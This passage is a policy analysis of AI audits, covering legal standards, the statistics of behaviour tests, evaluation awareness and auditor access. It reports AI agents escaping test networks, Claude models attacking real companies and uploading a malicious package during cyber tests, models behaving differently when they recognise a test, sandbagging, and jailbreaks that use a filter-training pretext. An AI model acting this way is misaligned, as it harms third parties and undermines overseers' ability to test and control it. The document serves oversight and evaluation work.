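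An audit can still involve the model's behaviour. If the developer promises particular tests in its framework, the auditor can check that staff ran them and that the published summary matches the results. The auditor may also need test results to check compliance with the ban on false statements. For example, a developer that claims its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests might have made a materially false statement if they block only half. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The Act does not forbid auditors from running their own tests, but a developer could argue that its duty to share "materials" does not extend to letting them experiment on the model.

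The agents' escape in the Hugging Face incident would probably not count as a "critical safety incident" under the Act, because the Attorney General's account mentions no deaths or injuries. It would count if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An auditor would still have something to examine, because the framework must cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI promised in its framework that staff would verify the isolation of every test network, the escape would be strong evidence of a breach. If OpenAI promised only to monitor the tests, the auditor might have to report that it had complied.

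### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" AI system goes on the market or into service. The maker, which the law calls the provider, must show that the system meets requirements in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The type of system determines who assesses it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out three routes, but its wording predates amendments made in 2026.

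Makers assess their own systems for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. A lender that builds its own credit model, for example, would assess it without an outside body.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, follow different rules. Their makers may assess the systems themselves or use an outside organisation called a notified body, provided they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, while the Commission adopts common specifications itself. If neither exists, or the maker has not applied them in full, a notified body must do the assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of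 the notified body. An EU police force that wanted cameras like those in South Wales might therefore buy a system that a public authority had already assessed.

AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in those laws, with the AI requirements added. A notified body takes part where the product law requires one.

In a self-assessment, the maker mainly examines documents and internal controls. Under Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the maker verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks the design and development process. The documentation includes the test results, so a lender could carefully complete the whole procedure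 without anyone outside the company running its model.

The party responsible for the system carries out this examination itself, so the procedure is not an audit in the sense used here. But self-assessment forces the maker to create records that a regulator or auditor can examine later, and a false declaration is easier to challenge than no declaration.

A notified body also assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, so the routes differ mainly in who does the examining. VDE, a German technical association, describes a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, that is meant to make these assessments more consistent. It would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence required for each provision of the Act.

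Harmonised standards help decide the assessment route for biometric systems, and they also give makers a way to show compliance. If a system conforms to a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard can thus turn a general duty, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, into something a maker can measure.

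A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A lender whose model updates itself within limits set in advance might therefore rely on one assessment for many versions, although an auditor would want evidence about each version.

The standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that this delay and the slow creation of national arrangements for conformity assessment put a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. According to Cooley, the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for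 stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The lender's credit model is a stand-alone system, so its maker has 16 more months to comply.

The Commission can also extend outside assessment from biometrics to the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Because the duties have been postponed, evidence on how well self-assessment prevents harm will be scarce for some time.

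### Precise rules and open standards

Illinois and the EU both wrote general duties and left much of the detail for later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers who adopt a rule settle its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. If they adopt a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or official settles much of the content afterwards. ("Standard" in this sense means an open-ended legal duty, whereas a harmonised standard is a technical document and may be very precise.)

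A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first, but it takes less work to use, because the people who obey or enforce it don't each have to work out what it requires. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when the same situation arises often, and standards tend to take less when it is rare or varied.

Some invented figures show how this applies to AI audits. Suppose a state would spend $10 million writing precise audit criteria for frontier models, and the criteria would cut $1 million from the cost of each audit. With five large frontier developers each audited once a year, the criteria would save $5 million a year and pay for themselves after two years, but only if they still fit the models of that time. Now suppose precise criteria for credit models also cost $10 million but save each of 2,000 lenders $50,000 a year. They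 would save $100 million a year in total and pay for themselves in just over five weeks. Precise criteria therefore look sensible for lenders, while the case for them is much weaker for frontier developers. New York City has roughly followed the precise approach with the bias audits it requires of hiring software.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative American think tank, argues that frontier AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up and that requiring transparency is the right starting point. A precise rule can also distort what it measures. If a statute named one virology test and a pass mark, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test even though the model could still give dangerous help.

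However, Kaplow assumes that a court or official will eventually say what an open standard means. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and there are so few developers that judges may seldom hear a case. In the early years, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer will usually decide what a proper audit involves. The requirement to report the audit's method helps somewhat, because officials and rival auditors can compare the published versions, except for anything a developer has redacted.

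### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Illinois General Assembly did not define. In American accountancy, generally accepted auditing standards are the profession's requirements for how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and report. The criteria auditors apply come from a separate set of requirements, generally accepted accounting principles, which govern how a company states its profits and debts. AI safety has no equivalent of these principles.

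Trade associations made this gap their main objection to the bill. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, which campaigns against much internet regulation. Bos said developers would have to commission "undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties, and argued that no auditor could judge whether a risk was "unreasonable" or human oversight "meaningful". The version Bos criticized prohibited deploying models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The enacted Act does not contain that ban, so part of the objection no longer applies, but its definition of catastrophic risk still refers to meaningful oversight.

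CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, asked the governor of Illinois to follow Virginia's approach instead in its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). Virginia ordered a study of whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent verification organisations, which California law already provides for. CCIA wanted Illinois to find out whether qualified auditors exist, and which standards they would apply, before requiring anyone to hire them.

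Both associations represent technology companies, which have an interest in fewer duties. The gap they describe is real but narrower than they suggest. An auditor could follow an existing standard for work outside financial accounts, such as the IAASB's ISAE 3000. There are no agreed criteria for the safe development of frontier models, but the Illinois Act partly avoids the need for them by using the developer's own framework.

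ISAE 3000 would also discourage vague frameworks somewhat, because it rules out vague expectations as criteria. An auditor who followed it could not simply report that a developer had complied with a promise that it "may" consult experts, and should instead report that the promise could not be tested. Whether auditors will read the Act this way is uncertain, particularly if a competitor reads it more leniently. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which could settle such questions early.

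There is a good case for leaving most of the content to later standard-setting. Legislators in 2026 could not know which tests would be informative for the models of 2028, and statutes are slow to amend. A technical body can revise its standards more often and use the first audits' findings. The Illinois Act partly allows for this by requiring developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so a new standard can enter the audit without an amendment. From January 2029, the agency must also report annually on developments relevant to the Act and include any changes it recommends.

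The NYU Stern Center adds that the requirement will itself encourage people to develop methods and expertise, and that the period before 2028 gives them time to do so. The incentive argument seems right, since few firms would train staff for audits that nobody has to buy. But there is reason to doubt the timing, because EU legislators also set a date, expecting the standards to be ready before it, and then had to move it. Illinois audits can go ahead without a finished standard, but the first ones may differ greatly from one another.

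Leaving the content for later also gives the audited companies considerable influence in the meantime, because they write the frameworks and can afford to send experts to standards committees. A legislature could limit that influence without choosing any technical test, for example by requiring each commitment in a framework to name the action, the person responsible and the record that would prove the action was taken.

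### Grading process and outcomes separately

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed one way to make the content of an examination more definite. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they designed a procedure in which outside experts grade both how an organisation built a system and what resulted. They call this "assurance" and use "audit" only for a retrospective check on outcomes, but their procedure is an audit in the broader sense used here.

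The examiner starts by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each group should be at every stage, from deciding that an AI system is worth building to monitoring the finished product. The examiner interviews these people using prepared questions and collects data, source code, models and documentation.

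The examiner then fills in a "maturity matrix", grading the process and outcome for each topic separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how staff do the task today gets "lagging" for process. The outcome is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

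A lender could get quite different grades for its process and its outcomes. If its staff compared approval rates for men and women before releasing a model, recorded the results and had a manager sign them off, the process would look good, even if a later change in the mix of applicants pushed the ratio between those rates below the legal minimum. Another lender might never check and still have an acceptable ratio by luck. An audit of outcomes alone would pass the second lender and give no warning about its next model.

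The examiner combines the grades into one of four overall findings:

1. The examiner did not have adequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system fell short of baseline expectations.
3. The system met the baseline, but there was no evidence that it met best practice.
4. The system met best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The finding of inadequate access, meaning that auditors saw too little to judge, is especially useful because it would give auditors who met heavy restrictions an alternative to an unsupported pass or an accusation of non-compliance. The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but it does not expressly provide for this finding.

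Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on two real systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents, which the company had already withdrawn. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system, still in testing, meant to help allocate housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that a behaviour test could hardly have found. One employee traced the labelling tool to the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, despite thin evidence that the project was feasible. A user of the housing system wanted concrete information about its effects on people but had no way to get it.

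These trials are useful evidence that interviews can reveal failures of process, but they barely test the rest of the procedure. The researchers acknowledge that they collected no information on outcomes in either trial, including the data used, the recorded performance of the models and the documentation. The half of the matrix that deals with outcomes is therefore largely untested. The researchers also used interviews about the labelling tool to design the matrix and then applied it to the same tool, so only the housing system tested the matrix on a new case. PwC, one of the largest accountancy firms, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the work, and such firms could gain from a market for AI assurance.

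Six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the procedure comprehensive, but one found it too high-level and another considered it less applicable to general-purpose AI. A third specialist could not imagine any former employer agreeing to such an outside examination, an obstacle that a legal duty would remove.

The process rows could help an Illinois auditor make the required assessment of a frontier developer's internal controls. The outcome rows would need much more work, because someone would have to write criteria for each catastrophic risk. The top grades also compare a system with the best current practice. If no developer yet has a reliable way to keep a model inside its test environment, a company could match its best competitors and still have an unsafe system.

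## What tests of behaviour can and cannot show

An auditor can learn from a developer's published framework that the developer has promised to block requests for help with biological weapons. Somebody has to send the model such requests and record its answers to find out whether it blocks them. A court or regulator can use the result as evidence, provided it knows how the tester derived the final number from the legal requirement.

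### From a legal requirement to a number

The tester starts by choosing a measurable property to stand for the criterion. If the criterion is that safeguards must be effective, an obvious candidate is the share of requests that the model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how leading models respond to biological research questions, shows why this can mislead. The model with the highest refusal rate, Kimi K2.6, was almost useless at telling requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at telling them apart. The study measured this ability with a statistic called Youden's J, which in this setting amounts to:

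J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and 93 per cent of harmless ones has a J (the first rate minus the second) of 0.02. A model that refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones has a J of 0.70. A regulator concerned only with catastrophe might still prefer the first model, because it lets through 5 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 20. The choice of measure therefore depends on the purpose of the law, and legislators should not leave it entirely to the tester.

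Testers then choose the inputs. For a credit model, a random sample of last year's applications may be enough. Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a general-purpose model, so testers write prompts themselves, take them from real conversations or have another model generate them.

If the law covers what a capable criminal could do with the model, the tester also has to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. This can mean trying many instructions, giving the model tools and allowing it repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing a version with limited safety training may help, since a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered.

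Somebody then has to decide which answers count as failures. People are slow at this, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report on the model, Anthropic describes testing such judges for favouritism. Several Claude models scored records of an AI agent's conduct from 0 to 10, and were told in some cases that Claude had produced the record and in others that another company's model had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when told the work was Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points.

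The last step is to report how uncertain the score is. A general-purpose model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and small choices by the tester also affect the score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the setup for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. A single score reported without a range may therefore reflect one lucky or unlucky setup.

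### What developers want from outside testers

According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, which gives the developers' view, third-party testers can confirm a developer's results, test the same safety claims by different methods, and provide extra staff and expertise.

Outsiders may confirm a result by rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing their design or following the reasoning from the scores to the decision to release. A reviewer might ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. In cybersecurity, a reviewer might ask whether a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model hunts for a hidden piece of information, tests real hacking or just puzzle-solving. Outsiders who use their own methods can find problems that the developer's tests were not designed to find. Some attack the safeguards as a criminal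 would, for instance by repeating a refused request in different ways over a long conversation until the model complies.

The Forum acknowledges several limits. Testers who want to repeat a result may need a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which are often hard to get. A document review covers the intended design at one moment, and an attack's success depends heavily on the tester's skill. The most dangerous attacks might emerge only after release. The Forum gives no figures for how often attacks succeed and does not specify what test result should stop a release.

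Its report describes a service that developers use when they think it will be informative, and does not cover regulatory compliance. A developer could therefore satisfy a statute that required only "third-party testing" without anyone judging the developer's claims.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failures. If every trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians often take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

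p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For a system with 10 million uses a day, the bounds look like this:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million | about 10 |

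The last column gives upper bounds, not forecasts. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.1 per cent, so the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

The Opus 4.6 system card gives a real example, in which Anthropic reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests that people had earlier made to Claude Code, its programming tool, while working on the company's own software. Its checks flagged no action that might amount to sabotage. By the same formula, this result is compatible with sabotage in up to one request in 3,000. The test has the advantage of using requests from real work, but they all came from one company, and the result depends on the checks catching sabotage when it happens. If the checks caught only half the cases, the bound would double to one in 1,500.

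The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by sending 30 prompts 100 times each. If the model's failures depend entirely on the prompt, this tests only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

A low failure rate also offers less protection against somebody who keeps trying. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, that overall chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

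Running three million trials may be practical when each is a short question and a computer marks the answer, but it is much less practical when a model works on its own for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's test incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At 10 hours each, even 3,000 runs would take 30,000 hours of computer time, and somebody would have to check the records.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

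The formula gives a bound for inputs like those in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how far real inputs can differ from these in tests of whether a model admits to being an AI. Earlier work had relied almost entirely on questions written by researchers or machines, such as "Are you a robot?" The institute instead asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 typed or spoken queries in five languages. Only 31 per cent of participants asked directly.

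UK AISI tested 17 text models and 6 speech models and found that wording and context affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. A single instruction to conceal the model's identity brought disclosure below 30 per cent, even for the best models. A business could add such an instruction after the developer's tests, and an auditor who tested the model without it would see much more disclosure than the business's customers do. The participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios, so even these queries only approximate real use.

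Attackers also make testing harder because they choose inputs to make the system fail. Anthropic's reviewers found that people could often trick Opus 4.6 into writing fake grassroots hate posts by telling it that the posts would help train hate-speech filters. In rare cases, the model gave significant help with explosives when the request used scientific language. A test that used only blunt requests would have missed both failures.

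Attackers also change their methods over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud and cyberattacks, and how misuse had changed since its 2025 reports. The company says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. The 63 per cent figure could therefore be too low, because an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than one whose attempts are independent. It could also be too high, because a developer that bans suspicious accounts may stop an attacker long before the thousandth try.

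### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in the test than in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. The test records came from 13 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

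The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked directly, not how often they consider whether they are being tested unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

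Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. UK AISI spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. In results that Anthropic published, the model mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models. Yet it was better than they were at recognising tests. When the institute showed it pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 and 72 per cent for the earlier models.

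Apollo Research saw no egregious misconduct in preliminary tests of the same model, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. It also agreed to a statement that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the behaviour can get worse. Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments that strengthened or weakened internal patterns tracking test awareness in open-weight models. In realistic scenarios, weakening this awareness in Qwen3 raised the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks from 20.1 to 41.8 per cent. The same kind of change in QwQ lowered the rate from 36.2 to 28.8 per cent, possibly because a model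 is less inclined to refuse when it suspects a simulation. A model's written remarks about being tested may also affect its answers less than they appear to, since inserting or deleting such remarks in the reasoning of eight open-weight models changed the answers only slightly.

How a model interprets the test may matter as well. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and concluded that a single awareness score mixes traits that do not vary together. A test report should therefore name the kind of awareness the tester measured.

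A model may still behave differently in tests after its remarks about being tested are suppressed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a certain style more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers suppressed every detected mention of testing in the models' reasoning, the gap between test and real use was still 7.0 per cent in one model and 65.3 per cent in another. The researchers trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that a model can treat tests differently without mentioning them, but not that ordinary models do so.

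Auditors with access to a model's internal workings can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six open-weight models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Test results can also depend on who the auditor is. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that some leading models behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. They could, for example, become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

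Krywko quotes two researchers who disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample the model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the study on recognising users, objects that random samples of use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples would show an auditor whether the test results also hold in ordinary use, but the auditor would still need artificial tests for dangers that have not yet occurred.

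### Abilities that a weak test misses

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when the test is for hacking or weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues measured this effect for one ability, recognising when it is being tested. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions and chose the best set of up to five for each model, using a fifth of the records to choose the set and other records to check it. The fixed set understated recognition by up to 0.08 in AUROC, although for one model, GPT-5.4, it worked about as well as the tailored set.

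That is large relative to the full range across the 12 models, which was only 0.13. If a statute named one fixed set of prompts, a model's rank could depend on how well those prompts happened to suit it. A better rule would require a stated amount of effort, such as a minimum number of prompting strategies for each model, and leave the choice of prompts to the tester.

The format of a test can also hide behaviour. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers may lose some of its ability to write coherent text. A lender's model of this kind might respond to a standard safety prompt with nonsense. An automatic judge could mark this as harmless, even though the model might still answer "yes" to a harmful proposal.

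A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues assumed that their models answered honestly, and say that neither they nor earlier researchers had tested this assumption. More effort in prompting may not help much if a model can hide an ability.

### Systems that change after the test

Customers usually reach a general-purpose model through an address on the provider's servers, and the provider can change what runs there. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a shift in those probabilities for the same prompt suggests that something has changed. The researchers checked 189 addresses from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses, about 15 per cent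 of those checked.

Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The method does not show that any change made a model less safe. But when the researchers asked two of the providers about suspected changes, both said they could not share details, so a customer would not have known whether to repeat a test.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it is delivered, for instance by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model itself. After either change, earlier test results may no longer apply to the product, and *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive.

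Customers also modify models themselves. Fraser and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful, so a lender could weaken a model's safety without meaning to. But the evidence is mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs* found that harmless fine-tuning could raise or lower measured safety, depending on the benchmark and scoring method. It is safest to assume that a developer's test result does not apply to a customer's modified version until somebody has tested that version.

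### When the test environment is wrong

In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The assessment is the company's own account, but it is unusually informative about what can go wrong with a test. Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate independently.

Another fault, besides the open internet connection, was that none of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's machine.

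Small details of the environment also had large effects, so testers using different setups could accurately report different rates for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record, it acted against the real company's website in about 69 per cent of the reruns. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left the rate at about 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A forceful instruction that access was prohibited reduced it to zero.

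By September, after closer study, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. It had said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. But in reruns, clearer signs that they were real made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

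The models' statements could mislead an automated judge as well. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. An auditor who relies on an AI judge should probably have it score at least a sample of records both with and without the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated. It had also compared two versions of Mythos 5, one trained without certain training exercises that teach a model to respect limits. That version did slightly worse on the alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation between runs, but it could still have been real.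 Anthropic released that version, which staff found more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

The company then simulated the incident and recorded how often models took at least one severely harmful action. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 33 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone could move each of the last two figures by 7 or 8 points, so the test cannot rank the two newer models. It does show that both took such actions much less often than Mythos 5 in this scenario.

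The figures do not show how often any of the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in practice. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

An auditor should therefore check the test environment before trusting the score. The checks would include trying to reach the internet from inside, confirming that the stop command works and comparing the safeguards with those in the product. Some tests deliberately allow internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had given it that access. The important safeguards in such a test are clear limits on what the model may do and someone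 ready to stop it.

### What a test report should state

Defenders of testing can reply that a test can be useful without proving that a system will never fail. It can support a limited claim, such as "this version failed in no more than 0.1 per cent of requests like these, with 95 per cent confidence". A regulator who knows how much harm a failure would do can use that claim to judge whether the rate is acceptable. For wrong answers about opening hours, it may be. A sample of real decisions can also directly measure some legal criteria, such as a ratio of approval rates.

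This reply is sound, but it largely does not cover rare catastrophes. For harm on the scale that the Illinois Act addresses, even one failure in a million uses could be far too many. Testers can sometimes check instead whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. If it cannot complete the necessary steps after a serious effort to elicit them, the failure rate of its safeguards matters less. If it can, the case for safety has to rest partly on measures other than tests, such as monitoring and internal controls.

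The Illinois Act does not say what an auditor's account of a behaviour test must contain. A statute could require every test report used as evidence to state:

- the legal criterion, the property that the tester measured and why one stands for the other;
- the exact version of the system, the dates of the test, and any difference in settings or safeguards from the product that customers use;
- where the inputs came from, and how they compare with real use and known attacks;
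- how hard the tester tried to draw out the system's abilities, including tools, prompting strategies, attempts and time;
- who or what scored the results, and how often a human check found the scorer wrong;
- the number of trials, how many were independent, every failure and every discarded run;
- the upper bound on the failure rate, and the number of failures this would allow at the expected level of use;
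- any evidence that the system recognised the test, and how the tester looked for it;
- how the tester verified the environment.

Test reports should state the bound alongside the number of failures, because "no failures in 3,000 trials" sounds much more reassuring than "up to 10,000 failures a day". Some other details, such as successful attacks, would be dangerous to publish and should go only to the auditor and the regulator.

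The law should also allow a tester to report that a test was inconclusive, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. A developer that needs a favourable result could then hire a less careful tester, so the duty to report should cover inconclusive and abandoned tests too.

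## Access to the system and verification of the evidence

A test report can contain all these items and still be false, so an auditor has to check it. How much she can check depends on what the developer lets her see and do.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the answers, and sometimes also the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on her own data. White-box access covers the full weights and everything the network computes from them.

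An auditor may also need documents, training data and interviews with staff. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts documents and data on the same scale as access to the model. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, produced the report. In practice, an auditor can have either kind of access without the other. For instance, anyone can download an open-weight model without seeing any emails about the decision to release it.

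| Access | Claims an auditor can check | Claims that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The product refuses these requests, or approves women at 80 per cent of the rate for men | The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Partial internal outputs and limited fine-tuning | The model refuses firmly, and cannot do the task even after training that removes its refusals | The model does not recognise tests without mentioning it |
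| Full weights | The tested file is the approved one, and shows no known internal sign of recognising tests | The developer reported every test, and the right person approved the release |
| Documents, data and staff | Staff ran the promised tests and reported all of them | The model behaves as the documents describe |

Charnock and colleagues point out that a product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that caps on queries can leave an evaluator with too few results. At 100 queries a day, the 3,000 trials needed for an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent would take a month.

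An auditor who can see a model's internal probabilities learns more from each query. If the model refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who sees only the answer would record a refusal, but the probabilities might show that the word "Sure" had a 30 per cent chance of coming first, which suggests that about three attempts in ten would begin with compliance.

Some experiments also require the evaluator to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries do not allow. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one on OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks.

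With the full weights, an evaluator can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8 per cent. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of the apparent test recognition. The higher figure is less direct evidence, though, because it depends on whether researchers correctly identified which internal patterns mean "this is a test".

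Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that this access is unnecessary or offer an equivalent. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and would benefit from the rule, but the rule is a sensible starting point because it ties the auditor's access to what the company has already found useful.

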